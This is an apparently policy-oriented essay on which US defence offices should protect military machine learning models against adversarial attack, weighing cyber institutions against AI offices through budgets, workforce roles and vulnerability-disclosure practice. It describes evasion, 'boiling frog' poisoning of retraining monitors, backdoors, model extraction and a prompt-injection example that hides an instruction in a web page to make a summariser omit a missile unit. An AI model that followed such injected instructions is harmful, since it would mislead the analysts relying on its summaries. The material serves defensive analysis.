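# Should military cybersecurity institutions own the defence against adversarial machine learning?

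## Attacks on machine learning models and the offices that might handle them

Adversarial machine learning is the study and practice of attacking and defending machine learning models. It matters to armed forces because they now use such models to sort imagery, watch computer networks for intruders and summarise reports. The flagship AI platform of the US Department of Defense (DoD) is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for command and control and for fusing intelligence (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). An opponent who makes the models in such a system give wrong answers can mislead its users without breaking into the computers it runs on.

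Defence ministries have had cybersecurity offices for decades but AI offices for only a few years, and it is not obvious which should handle attacks on machine learning models. The cybersecurity offices are a natural candidate because they already guard the machines and networks. Whether they are the right choice depends partly on how the attacks work and partly on what each office does now.

### Four ways to attack a model

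A machine learning model gets its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. Engineers begin with a flexible mathematical function, $f(x;\theta)$. Here $x$ is the input in the form of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph or the sizes and timings of packets on a network, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the function, called parameters. A large model has billions of them. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the function's outputs with the right answers for a large set of examples and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the error. The engineers then usually fix $\theta$ and use the model on unlabelled inputs. The parameters capture whatever regularities in the examples helped to reduce the error, rather than a written rule that a tank has tracks and a gun, and these can include regularities that no human would have chosen to rely on.

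A model-level attack targets what a model has learned, through the model's inputs, training data or outputs. Four types matter most here.

An evasion attack changes the input $x$ and leaves the model's parameters $\theta$ alone. The attacker looks for an altered input that still serves the attacker's purpose but produces the wrong output. In images and sound, the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020), a paper by researchers from the US Army, the National Security Agency and the DoD's AI office of the time, describes an attacker who modifies malicious software until the model that guards a network classifies it as harmless. It also describes the reverse, in which the attacker provokes false alarms until the model no longer gives its users valid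 answers.

Poisoning corrupts the training examples, so that training produces a different $\theta$. Some network monitors learn a baseline of normal traffic, flag whatever departs from it, and keep retraining on live data. Shipp and colleagues describe how a patient intruder can exploit this with a "boiling frog" attack. The intruder sends traffic that is slightly odd but too close to the baseline to raise an alert, and the baseline shifts a little when the monitor retrains. The intruder then sends something slightly odder, and after enough rounds the monitor treats malicious activity as normal. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, so that the model fails only when a trigger chosen by the attacker appears.

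In model extraction, the attacker submits inputs, records the outputs and uses the pairs to train a copy. If a model screens attachments on a military mail server, for example, an opponent could send thousands of harmless test files, note which ones get through, and build a rough copy on which to practise evasion in private. How useful this practice is depends on whether an attack that works on one model also works on another. Shipp and colleagues point out that this question is of special interest to governments, whose models may not be open to inspection. They also cite poisoning experiments in which simple changes to the training procedure made earlier attacks fail, so such transfer is far from certain.

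Prompt injection is specific to language models. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them, so an attacker can hide instructions in the material. If an analyst has an assistant summarise foreign web pages, and one page contains an invisible instruction to leave out a certain missile unit, the summary may omit that unit. An attack can do more harm when the model can act as well as write. The DoD has already given its personnel Google's Gemini model through GenAI.mil, and another project, Agent Network, is meant to put AI agents into command-and-control systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

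### The comparison with a software flaw

The vulnerability that cybersecurity staff know best is a mistake in code. A program might copy an incoming message into memory without checking its length, so that an overlong message spills into neighbouring memory and lets the sender run commands. A programmer adds the missing check, the vendor releases a patch, and the hole is gone from every computer on which administrators install it. Many tools and procedures support this cycle. For instance, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own identifier, and a companion scoring system ranks flaws by severity so that administrators know what to fix first.

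Weaknesses in models fit badly into the cycle of finding a flaw, repairing it and distributing the repair. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), which reports on a July 2022 workshop of security practitioners, machine learning researchers, lawyers and officials, gives the fullest account of why. The weakness arises from the interaction of the training data with the training algorithm rather than from a faulty line of code, and engineers can seldom predict it before training the model or test every input that might expose it. Repair may mean retraining, which can be expensive, can make the model worse at its ordinary work, and is sometimes not feasible. Where an organisation retrains continuously, or adapts one central model separately for many devices, each version can have different weaknesses, so an attack or repair that works on one version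 may not work on another.

It can even be unclear what counts as a vulnerability. The workshop's example was a person who defeats a face recognition system by wearing sunglasses. The military equivalent would be a crew that repaints its vehicles, and a target-recognition model then misses them. The crew may have attacked the model or may just have used camouflage, and whoever writes the incident report would have to choose between the two.

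Because machine learning models with known weaknesses often cannot be fully repaired, Musser and colleagues expected organisations to keep them in service more often than they would other flawed software, and to concentrate on limiting the damage. In a military setting, someone must therefore decide how much remaining risk is tolerable for each model.

The problem still belongs at least partly to cybersecurity. Musser and colleagues adopted a standard definition of a vulnerability, a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, which covers a model that an attacker can fool as well as a program with a missing check. They thought existing frameworks for managing security risk could be extended to such models, and recommended that practitioners try. They contrasted flaws in models only with those in familiar, patchable software, since flaws in hardware or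 industrial control systems may be difficult in some of the same ways. Shipp and colleagues went further and called the defence of models "naturally an area of cybersecurity". They added, however, that the usual security evaluations, such as penetration tests and red teaming (attacking one's own side's systems to find weaknesses), would need counterparts designed for models, and these hardly existed in 2020.

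An attack can also combine the two kinds. Shipp and colleagues complained that most research protected only the model and neglected the stages before and after it, from data collection to deployment. An intruder who breaks into a database to alter training examples uses an ordinary network intrusion to affect the model, and a defender who watches only the network or only the model may miss part of the attack.

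When the workshop met, most evidence of the threat still came from research settings. Participants knew of some real attacks on deployed models and expected more wherever money or strategic advantage was at stake.

### The US offices

Recent name changes make the American offices needlessly hard to follow. Since September 2025 the DoD has used "Department of War" as a secondary name. In September 2026 another executive order directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Vincent notes that this does not change existing regulations.

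The office most affected is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the adoption of AI across the department. It answered to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until 14 August 2025, when the Deputy Secretary moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). It was still there in May 2026. On 13 November 2026 it became the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The announcement concerned the name, the branding and the website. Laws, memos and nearly all studies use the older name, which remains easier to follow.

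The National Security Agency (NSA) set up an AI Security Center in 2023 inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. By October 2026 the agency was calling it the Super Intelligence Security Center, in a release on how organisations should prepare for AI-related incidents (NSA, 2026). On the network side, the Secretary of Defense raised a headquarters to a subordinate unified command under US Cyber Command in May 2025, and it is now called the DoD Cyber Defense Command, according to the official notice (Mavica, 2025). The department's Chief Information Officer (DoD CIO) now signs as the "DoW CIO".

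| Office | Answers to | Main job | What that job would let it do about a model-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD CIO | Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense | Sets policy for information technology and runs the cybersecurity programme | Make protection against poisoning, evasion and the rest a condition of using a system |
| US Cyber Command | Secretary of Defense | Defends DoD information systems; conducts operations in cyberspace | Pursue the attacker; set priorities for the forces that defend networks |
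| DoD Cyber Defense Command | US Cyber Command | Directs the daily running, security and defence of DoD networks | Order a compromised model off the network; block the source of hostile inputs |
| NSA and its AI Security Center | Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security | Foreign intelligence; security of national security systems and help for defence contractors | Warn of opponents' methods; publish mitigations and ways of evaluating models |
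| CDAO | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Supplies AI tools and platforms; guides AI policy | Choose, test and retrain models before and after delivery |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Secretary of Defense, under the statute that created the post | Oversees realistic testing of major systems before full production | Insist that such tests include attacks on models; report the results to Congress |

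The offices differ in how far they can compel others to act. According to its *About DCDC* page, the DoD Cyber Defense Command has a "unique directive authority for cyberspace operations", which allows it to give orders about network defence across the whole department. The NSA's centre mainly provides knowledge and advice. Breaking Defense reported that when General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced the centre, its listed tasks included work on best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks, all informed by foreign intelligence. The CDAO's strength is its closeness to the models, since it supports Maven and brought in GenAI.mil, but its orders to deliver AI quickly also give it a reason to be impatient with tests.

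### What it means to place the problem under an office

To say that an office should "own" the defence of models can mean any of five things.

1. Writing the policy, which means setting the rules that every programme must follow. The CIO already does this for software. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, describes guidance that the current CIO, Kirsten Davies, signed in August 2026. Congress has also demanded a security policy for all the department's AI, one that covers data poisoning and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that this policy is to extend or augment existing cybersecurity frameworks.

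2. Holding the budget, which means deciding how much goes on research, staff and tools. Money for AI in a cyber organisation is not necessarily money for defending AI. Cyber Command's request for "AI for Cyber Operations" rose from $5 million for fiscal 2026 to $138 million for fiscal 2027, according to Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, but the stated purpose is to help its operators find and answer malicious activity faster.

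3. Testing systems, which means attacking a model under controlled conditions and measuring how well it holds up, for instance by its robust accuracy, the share of cases it still gets right when an attacker with stated powers alters the inputs. The same defence act orders a cross-functional team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, and it bars the Secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational testing without first giving Congress a certification.

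4. Approving systems. An authorizing official decides whether a system's security risk is acceptable and grants or withholds an authorization to operate, under a procedure called the Risk Management Framework.

5. Responding to attacks in operation, which means noticing that something is wrong with a model in service, deciding whether to keep using it, and restoring it. For networks the DoD Cyber Defense Command leads this work on Cyber Command's behalf.

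Setting policy, funding, testing, authorizing systems and responding to attacks can be the responsibility of different offices, as they already are in ordinary computer security. For example, an intruder might slowly poison a network monitor that retrains on live traffic. The CIO could require every programme to record where its training data came from, and the office that pays for the monitor would have to fund a clean dataset to check it against. Testers would feed the monitor increasingly unusual traffic to see when it stopped raising alerts, and an authorizing official could then refuse to let it retrain on live data without supervision. If the attack still happened, the Cyber Defense Command could find the intruder and cut the connection, but it would probably need the engineers who built the monitor to work out which earlier version had not been poisoned.

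## The argument for using cybersecurity institutions, premise by premise

When several offices share the defence of a model, each can assume that another is handling a given task. A simpler arrangement would put the military's cyber institutions in charge of all of it. In the US these are chiefly the DoD CIO, Cyber Command and parts of the NSA. The case for choosing them is practical, and it rests on five premises:

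1. Model-level attacks are similar enough to software vulnerabilities for the same processes to cover them.
2. Cyber institutions have money, staff, legal authority and control over approval that AI offices lack.
3. They would in fact apply those assets to models.
4. The armed forces would lose few of the test methods specific to machine learning, or could prevent the loss.
5. No feasible separate office would do better.

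The list is a reconstruction. Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, although several writers have argued for pieces of it.

The conclusion depends on some premises more than others. The argument fails without premise 3, because large cyber budgets do nothing to protect models if cyber offices spend them all on networks. The argument could survive some loss of specialised test methods if the only alternative were an office that nobody would fund. It might even survive without premise 1, since a cyber institution whose procedures did not fit the problem could write new ones. But the institution would then start from nearly the same place as a new AI security office, with only money and authority as advantages.

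### Writers who come close to the argument

*Organizing for War-Winning AI* (Timperlake, 2026), a commentary, makes the most direct call for a military move, proposing to shift AI from the CDAO into Cyber Command. Its model is the Manhattan Project, which paired theoretical physicists with a forceful engineering general. The proposal's main attraction is that AI would gain a four-star commander without the need for a new post. Timperlake worries about whether AI can be trusted under attack and expects the merged command to supply rigorous quality assurance, but does not explain how a command that defends networks would test a model. Because the proposal covers AI as a whole, Cyber Command would also take over the delivery of AI tools. It would then face the same pressure to deliver quickly that makes the CDAO poorly placed to judge its own products.

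Several years earlier, two RAND researchers, Waltzman and Szayna (2019), made a more careful case in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*. They began with the Morris worm, a program that spread across the internet in November 1988. Within weeks Carnegie Mellon University had a computer emergency response team, and others soon copied it. When another worm showed that the teams were not coordinating, they formed a worldwide forum, which had over 400 members by 2019. Waltzman and Szayna wanted to extend this network to machine learning. They also complained that the team the Pentagon set up in 2017 to bring machine learning into its operations had no explicit mandate to work out how an enemy might deceive its models.

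That omission is a fair reason to doubt that people responsible for fielding AI will defend it unprompted. But Waltzman and Szayna did not think the response teams were ready either. They described an experiment in which rotating a revolver in a scene made a vision system classify it as a mousetrap, without anyone gaining access to the system. They judged such an attack to be beyond the experience of the teams' staff, who would need colleagues with new kinds of expertise. The teams are also part of a loose network of public and private bodies, not a military command.

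*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this argument in substance. It is a position paper from the Software Engineering Institute, a Carnegie Mellon centre that the DoD funds. It treats AI red teaming as a branch of ordinary cyber red teaming and argues that there is "no need to rebuild cyber institutions for the sake of AI security". A model usually sits inside layers of conventional software, and an attacker takes whichever route is easiest, so a red team that examines only the model or only the software does not imitate a real attacker. Cyber red teams already have rules of engagement, methods for profiling likely attackers, disclosure procedures and shared tools, and they adapted to cloud services and connected devices without starting again.

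Sinha and colleagues supported this with a review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers reported exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported stages such as scanning or vulnerability analysis. Sinha and colleagues read the two gaps as complementary, which is reasonable. Still, the review contains no published example of a cyber red team successfully attacking a model, though military teams presumably publish little of what they do. Sinha and colleagues want the two sets of skills combined, but cyber teams could add AI specialists or AI teams could add cyber specialists. They express no preference about whose office should house the combined skills.

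Some cyber commanders already regard the work as theirs, though that does not mean they are ready for it. Clark's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology* quotes General Timothy Haugh, then head of both the NSA and Cyber Command, describing the defence of models as a task for the NSA's centre. In Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank of Army Cyber Command acknowledged that the Army was at a "very nascent stage" of working out how to protect its own AI.

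### The judgement of the 2022 workshop

The best-known support for premise 1 is the July 2022 workshop that Musser and colleagues reported. Its organisers included people from Georgetown, Stanford and Microsoft. Jonathan Elliott, the chief of test and evaluation in the testing division of the DoD's CDAO, took part, but none of the twenty people listed in the report as authors or additional participants worked for a military cyber organisation.

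Each of the four differences the workshop found between AI and software vulnerabilities interferes with a different step of the usual process. A reviewer has no faulty line of code to find, and the vendor may have no patch to send. A database entry can soon describe a model version that nobody runs, and a user may not know whether an odd result is an attack worth reporting.

Participants nevertheless thought the existing mechanisms were probably broad enough for "many types" of AI vulnerability. They meant the identifiers and severity scores already used for software, and coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the vendor about a flaw privately and publishes after the vendor has had time to fix it. They did not think the four differences justified a separate set of processes.

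There were sensible grounds for this. The programme that issues the identifiers generally lets a product's owner define what counts as a vulnerability in it, which leaves room for unusual cases. System administrators already leave flawed software running when a patch would be slow or difficult. Musser and colleagues also cited the DoD's instruction on vulnerability management when they distinguished remediation, which removes a weakness or the system that has it, from mitigation, which limits how often or how badly anyone can exploit it. Military procedure can therefore accommodate a weakness that nobody can patch.

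However, the judgement was a forecast. As of September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry in the US national vulnerability database about a machine learning model. It described an extraction attack that could help a sender get past a commercial spam filter. The recommendation was to "actively experiment" with extending cybersecurity processes. A majority of participants endorsed the recommendations, but individual authors did not necessarily agree with each one.

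Participants disagreed about whether to disclose flaws that have no patch. One argued that such flaws call for more secrecy, because publishing them helps attackers. Another replied that secrecy makes sense only while a vendor prepares a patch, so without one, users should be told at once and take their own precautions. This dispute would be especially difficult for armed forces. If a target-recognition model has a weakness that cannot be fixed, every unit that relies on it needs to know, but every extra person who knows makes a leak to the enemy more likely.

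The workshop supported carrying over cybersecurity procedures, but Musser and colleagues warned that organisations should not repurpose existing security teams without additional training and resources, because assessing AI vulnerabilities takes expertise distinct from that of cybersecurity practitioners. Even noticing an attack may require someone who knows machine learning or data science. Premise 2 covers whether armed forces have trained enough people with these skills.

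Several participants went further and thought that AI vulnerabilities were in some important respects more like algorithmic bias than like software flaws. Researchers on bias study how poor data and design choices make a model fail more for some groups of people than for others. Suppose a vehicle detector was trained mostly on summer photographs and misses half the trucks in snow. An opponent who notices can move trucks when it snows. A code review would not reveal this weakness, but an analyst who compared error rates by season would see it at once. Statisticians do this kind of analysis routinely, but network defence teams seldom do.

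*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) develops a similar idea. It proposes the broader term "flaw" for unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, and a dedicated disclosure process in which an adjudicator decides whether a reported issue is valid. Developers would first have to write down what the model is for, so that the adjudicator has something to judge the report against.

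### How far vulnerability databases have stretched

The experiment that the workshop recommended has since begun, and it has gone best with the software around models. MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, maintains a public catalogue of types of software weakness. It added an entry that covers prompt injection in 2024, according to the copy kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Records of individual flaws have followed. One that CIRCL reproduces describes a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and building code, and lists the affected releases and the first repaired ones, as a record for any other bug would.

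GitLab could repair its product because the product includes much more than a language model. The minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the identifier programme, describe a draft guide on when AI flaws should receive identifiers. The working group that drafted it found that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA goes further and argues that identifiers should generally cover only applications and frameworks, and that other mechanisms should track poisoned datasets. It considers susceptibility to adversarial inputs a statistical behaviour for application designers to work around. NVIDIA releases its own models and has an interest in keeping them out of a public list of flaws, but its reasoning follows the programme's definition of a vulnerability.

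If the boundary stays roughly there, premise 1 holds for only part of the problem. The established process would cover a prompt injection that works because an application gave its model too much access, but it mostly would not cover evasion of a target-recognition model, which may matter more to an army.

The comparison with software can mislead even people who know software well. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber authority, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many security professionals with experience of web applications assumed the two attacks were the same kind of problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into something like a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can stop this completely by passing the input to the database in a form that it can never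 interpret as a command. A language model has no separate channel for commands, so this fix does not work for prompt injection, and a complete fix may never exist.

The advice that followed was conventional security engineering. Designers should treat the model as a "confused deputy", an old term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf, and limit what the model can do. While it is reading an email from a stranger, it should have no more access to other systems than the stranger has. Designers should also log the model's actions, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may be visible. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong tool. The episode supports premise 1 for the system as a whole but undermines it for the repair. It also shows that a cyber institution understood the problem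 better than many of the practitioners it advises.

Vulnerability disclosure has moved in the same direction, though unevenly. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Policies that addressed AI were less likely to cover problems further from traditional security. Of these policies, 90% covered model extraction, 80% adversarial examples and 71% prompt injection, but only 27% covered jailbreaking. A military office buys many of its models, so a tester who jailbreaks one may find that the vendor does not treat the result as a vulnerability unless the contract requires it to.

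Reporting forms differ too. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that they had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said they needed to know the model's name, its version and the product through which the user had reached it, but most systems recorded only the name or left the other details to free text. After consulting 49 experts, Longpre and colleagues built a single form that can send one report to many recipients.

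One of the recipients is the CERT Coordination Center, the original emergency response team from 1988. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, its staff and a specialised AI response team review the reports, look for the same weakness in other vendors' products, and can issue the standard identifiers. This comes close to what the 2022 workshop recommended. The new form and specialist team feed a disclosure process that has existed for decades.

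The process has little spare capacity. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco counted 18,247 new identifiers in roughly the first fifteen weeks of 2026, almost 28% more than in the same period of 2025, and forecast about 70,000 for the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Federal help may not be aimed at attacks on models. An executive order of June 2026 called for an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA's participation, but Mayer Brown (2026) describes its purpose as coordinating the discovery and repair of software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse is therefore poor evidence that the government has extended its processes to attacks on models.

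### The case that adaptation will fail

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reject the workshop's judgement and consider attempts to adapt existing reporting processes to AI security "doomed to fail". They include researchers from IBM, the security company Palo Alto Networks and Germany's federal cybersecurity office. Some of the seven differences they name, such as the immaturity of defences, match the workshop's, but others are new and make premise 1 harder to defend.

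Attacks on models are too general to be worth recording in the usual way. Almost any model is open to evasion, so an entry saying that a particular model is vulnerable to it gives a defender no new information. Incidents could also be too frequent for existing procedures. A software flaw is one bug, whereas each altered input can be a separate incident, and a procedure that brings in lawyers, engineers and press officers every time would soon become unworkable. Severity also depends on how a model is used. A vision system that confuses red with green is a nuisance when it sorts apples at a checkout but a danger when it drives a car. Armed forces would meet this problem often, since one unit might use a detector to count trucks at a depot while another uses it to help choose targets, and a single severity score could not serve both.

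"Doomed" is nevertheless stronger than the analysis supports. Bieringer and colleagues derive eight shortcomings from these differences, but they call five of them simple and propose remedies for those, such as recording which weaknesses attackers actually exploit and releasing harmful inputs in batches. They also leave open whether gradual adaptation might be enough. Their subject, reporting incidents between organisations, is narrower than premise 1. Companies withhold models and data from one another as trade secrets, but a defence ministry can order its own offices to share them, although it may still lack access to the inside of a model it has bought.

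Sinha and colleagues reply to two of the objections. Cyber staff already manage flaws that nobody can fully repair, including Spectre, a class of weakness in modern processors, and the insecure protocol that directs traffic across the internet. They block known exploits, make new ones harder to develop and add layers of protection. Databases could likewise list evasion once, as a type of weakness, and give separate identifiers to specific attacks that work. That would answer the objection about generality, and the experience with Spectre shows that cyber staff can manage a flaw they cannot repair. However, the reply does not give defenders a way to judge how well a given model resists attack, and Sinha and colleagues concede that more than a decade of work on altered images has made little progress on robustness.

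Premise 1 is therefore about half right. Cyber processes are well suited to reporting flaws, coordinating vendors, protecting surrounding software and limiting damage. They are much weaker at establishing how vulnerable a model is, how much that matters for a particular mission, and whether a repair has worked.

### Extending a process and placing an organisation in charge

Even if premise 1 were wholly true, it would not show that cyber institutions should own the problem, because any competent organisation can follow their processes. Hospitals and banks use the standard identifiers for software flaws without giving Cyber Command control of their computers, and the CDAO could record weaknesses in its models in the same way while remaining responsible for them. The workshop recommended extending cyber processes but did not recommend putting military cyber organisations in charge, and there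 is little sign that participants considered the idea.

Musser and colleagues wrote mostly about civilian settings, and the high-risk systems they had in mind were those that affect housing, credit, employment and healthcare. They came closest to assigning ownership when they urged government agencies with authority over cybersecurity to explain how AI fits within it, though the agencies they discussed were civilian ones such as the Federal Trade Commission. But they advised organisations that deploy AI to involve specialists in adversarial machine learning at every stage of a product's development, so that its builders would not "outsource" security to a separate team. A distant cyber command could become such a team, as could a distant AI red team.

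There is still a good argument for making somebody clearly responsible. Bieringer and colleagues cite research showing that people in organisations tend to assume security is another team's job. They expect AI to make this worse, because it is often unclear when the AI staff should act and when the security staff should. A general could end the confusion by naming either office, so the reason to prefer the cyber office would have to come from what it could bring to the work, beginning with its money and staff.

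## Money and staff

The DoD asked Congress for $20.5 billion for "cyberspace activities" in fiscal 2027, 36% more than the $15.1 billion it requested for fiscal 2026. The figures below come from the Department of War's *Overview* (2026) of its budget and the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025). The parts for 2027 add up to slightly less than the total because of rounding.

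| Part of the request | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (networks, weapon systems, encryption, contractors) | $9.1 billion | $12.1 billion | +33% |
| Cyberspace operations (attack, defence, training) | $5.4 billion | $7.7 billion | +43% |
| Cyber Command's share of operations | $2.6 billion | $4.1 billion | +58% |
| Research and development | $612 million | $633 million | +3% |
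| Total | $15.1 billion | $20.5 billion | +36% |

Research grew least, although reliable defences for models are still a research problem.

No single office controls the $20.5 billion "cyber budget". The Congressional Research Service describes it as an aggregate of programmes run by the armed services and many agencies. Even within the money for operations, $3.6 billion goes to bodies other than Cyber Command. An office that took charge of defending models against attack could therefore draw only on its own share.

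AI offices seem to have plenty of money, contrary to another assumption behind the argument for cyber institutions. The same request includes $58.5 billion for AI and for linking sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. Of this, $46 billion is for computing infrastructure and depends on Congress passing a separate spending bill. The remaining $12.5 billion includes $2.2 billion for AI research and $2.3 billion for Maven and a related targeting network. This money is also spread across the department rather than concentrated in the CDAO, and most of it is for building and buying AI. The Department of War does promise resources to evaluate its AI tools and to test autonomous systems, but it says the testing of autonomous systems is meant to speed up delivery. It is not clear that much of the money will go to people whose job is to make models fail.

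### How much is for securing models

In its cyber request, the Department of War lists seven AI investments under cyberspace operations, one of which is "AI/ML systems vulnerabilities assessment and mitigation". The others include AI-assisted hunting for intruders and the use of AI to carry out cyber operations on a larger scale. The department gives no separate sum for any of the seven. Its key investments under cybersecurity include encryption, supply chains and zero trust (an approach that assumes intruders are already inside the network), but not the security of models.

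Cyber Command's own AI programme is just as hard to break down. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) describes four areas that the $138 million for fiscal 2027 would support. The first three are surveillance, offensive operations and defensive operations. The fourth groups "AI assurance" with command and control, model training and workforce development, again without a separate sum for assurance. The command expects the programme to shrink to $124 million in 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. That decline suits the introduction of new tools better than the testing of models, which may have to be repeated each time engineers retrain a model or an opponent finds a new attack.

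The clearest identifiable sum for protecting military AI is a $3.9 million contract that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) awarded to BAE Systems in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The contract, part of a programme called SABER, is to develop ways of assessing how vulnerable deployed military AI is to attack. DARPA's *SABER* notes that much earlier work on the robustness of AI concerned natural changes in data, such as those in a fast-changing environment, which no opponent causes on purpose. The contract is worth about one five-thousandth of the $20.5 billion cyber request. The DoD may be spending a good deal more than this on protecting models, because this is only one contract and the cyber total includes classified programmes, but the total is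 not evidence that it is.

### Sharing a budget with network defence

A small programme can benefit from being part of a large budget. Cyber Command funded the first $5 million of its AI programme by moving money from its operations and maintenance account to its research account, MeriTalk reported. It already had an AI task force, and Congress had told it to write a five-year plan for AI. A new office would have to persuade Congress to provide new money, and Congress generally forbids new programmes from starting when it passes only temporary funding. An established command also has budget officers, contracts and cyber ranges (closed networks for practising attacks), which a team that tests models could use from its first day.

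The same flexibility can work against the team. If its money is part of a larger line for network defence, a commander can move it to the network in an emergency, and Congress may never notice. Network defenders will usually have the more urgent case. In April 2026 Katherine Sutton, the Assistant Secretary for Cyber Policy, described two Chinese state-sponsored groups that had persisted in American infrastructure even after their discovery (Sutton (2026), in *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Policy*). Attacks on military models have left much less public evidence. The department has also set a deadline of the end of fiscal 2027 for bringing its information technology up to a target level of zero trust. Managers who fall behind on that will have to explain why, but they can put off testing a model without missing any published target.

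The risk is not a reason to keep the work out of a cyber budget. Congress could require the department to report a separate figure for securing models, which would make a transfer visible even if it did not prevent one. But the argument from money currently relies on a budget that gives no amount for that item.

### The cyber workforce and its model testers

The DoD's cyber workforce is large because the department defines it broadly. The DoW CIO's *Cyber Workforce Framework* covers everyone who builds, secures, operates or defends the department's cyber resources, as well as people who do related intelligence or support work. It sorts them into seven groups and gives each kind of job a numbered work role.

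*DOD 8140 Deep Dive* (Isnor, 2026), a set of slides from the CIO's office, puts the cybersecurity group at roughly a tenth of the workforce. The cybersecurity, information technology and support groups together make up about 90%, so most of the workforce is people such as system administrators, database administrators and help-desk staff. They are essential to a network, but few could be reassigned to attack a model.

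The framework does include a role, the AI Test and Evaluation Specialist (role 672), whose core tasks include testing AI tools against adversarial attacks in realistic operating conditions, according to the DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist*. The specialist also chooses ways to measure risk, tests hypotheses statistically and builds assurance cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is fit for use. The role requires knowledge of machine learning theory and the skill to judge how well a model will perform on data not used to train it.

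But the CDAO is responsible for this role. The CIO is responsible for the neighbouring role 671, the System Testing and Evaluation Specialist. That specialist's core tasks include analysing software and hardware tests and creating auditable evidence of security measures, according to the Department of Defense's *671 System Testing and Evaluation Specialist*. The jobs overlap because both specialists must decide how much assurance test results provide. The Principal Cyber Advisor, a post that Sutton holds, is responsible for a third role, the Red Team Specialist.

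The department's list of cyber jobs includes the right kind of tester, but only because the list extends beyond cyber institutions. This weakens the claim that cyber institutions already have the staff. As the office responsible for the role, the CDAO sets its standards but does not employ everyone in it, so Cyber Command could still hire such testers to the CDAO's standards.

### Qualifications and pay

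Cyber institutions have a stronger claim in managing people. Under the 8140 programme, named after its founding directive, staff must qualify for their roles in two stages. They first show that they have the basic knowledge, usually through a certificate, degree or training course. They then show on the job that they can do the work, and after that must complete 20 hours of further training a year. The armed services began reporting on the first stage for cybersecurity staff in February 2025.

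Data and AI staff are years behind, with a first-stage deadline of 15 February 2028. According to Isnor, the services will first report on these staff's on-the-job qualifications in the round due in January 2029. The 214 government courses that count towards the first stage cover the cybersecurity, information technology and support groups. The department has described the job of testing a model, but it will not know for some time how many of the people who hold that job are qualified.

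The main instrument for raising pay is the Cyber Excepted Service, a personnel system that lets managers hire civilians outside the usual competitive process and pay more for scarce skills. The DoW CIO lists it among the office's workforce programmes. AFCEA's *FY26 NDAA Highlights Cybersecurity* reports that the fiscal 2026 defence act requires higher pay for Cyber Excepted Service positions. A model tester would benefit only if the job were one of those positions, and uniformed staff would not benefit.

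A second benefit is an exemption from the DoD's civilian hiring freeze, which began in February 2025. In September, the DoD exempted every position in the cyber workforce framework. The framework includes the AI tester, and the exemption depends on the job rather than the office hiring for it, so it covers the CDAO's testers as well as Cyber Command's.

### An AI workforce that nobody had counted

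The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the DoD could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills. The department had defined AI work roles and identified some occupations, such as computer scientists, whose members did AI work. It had not assigned responsibility or set a timetable for the remaining steps, which included marking the roles in personnel databases and creating a qualification programme. As a result, it could not properly assess its current AI workforce or forecast what it would need.

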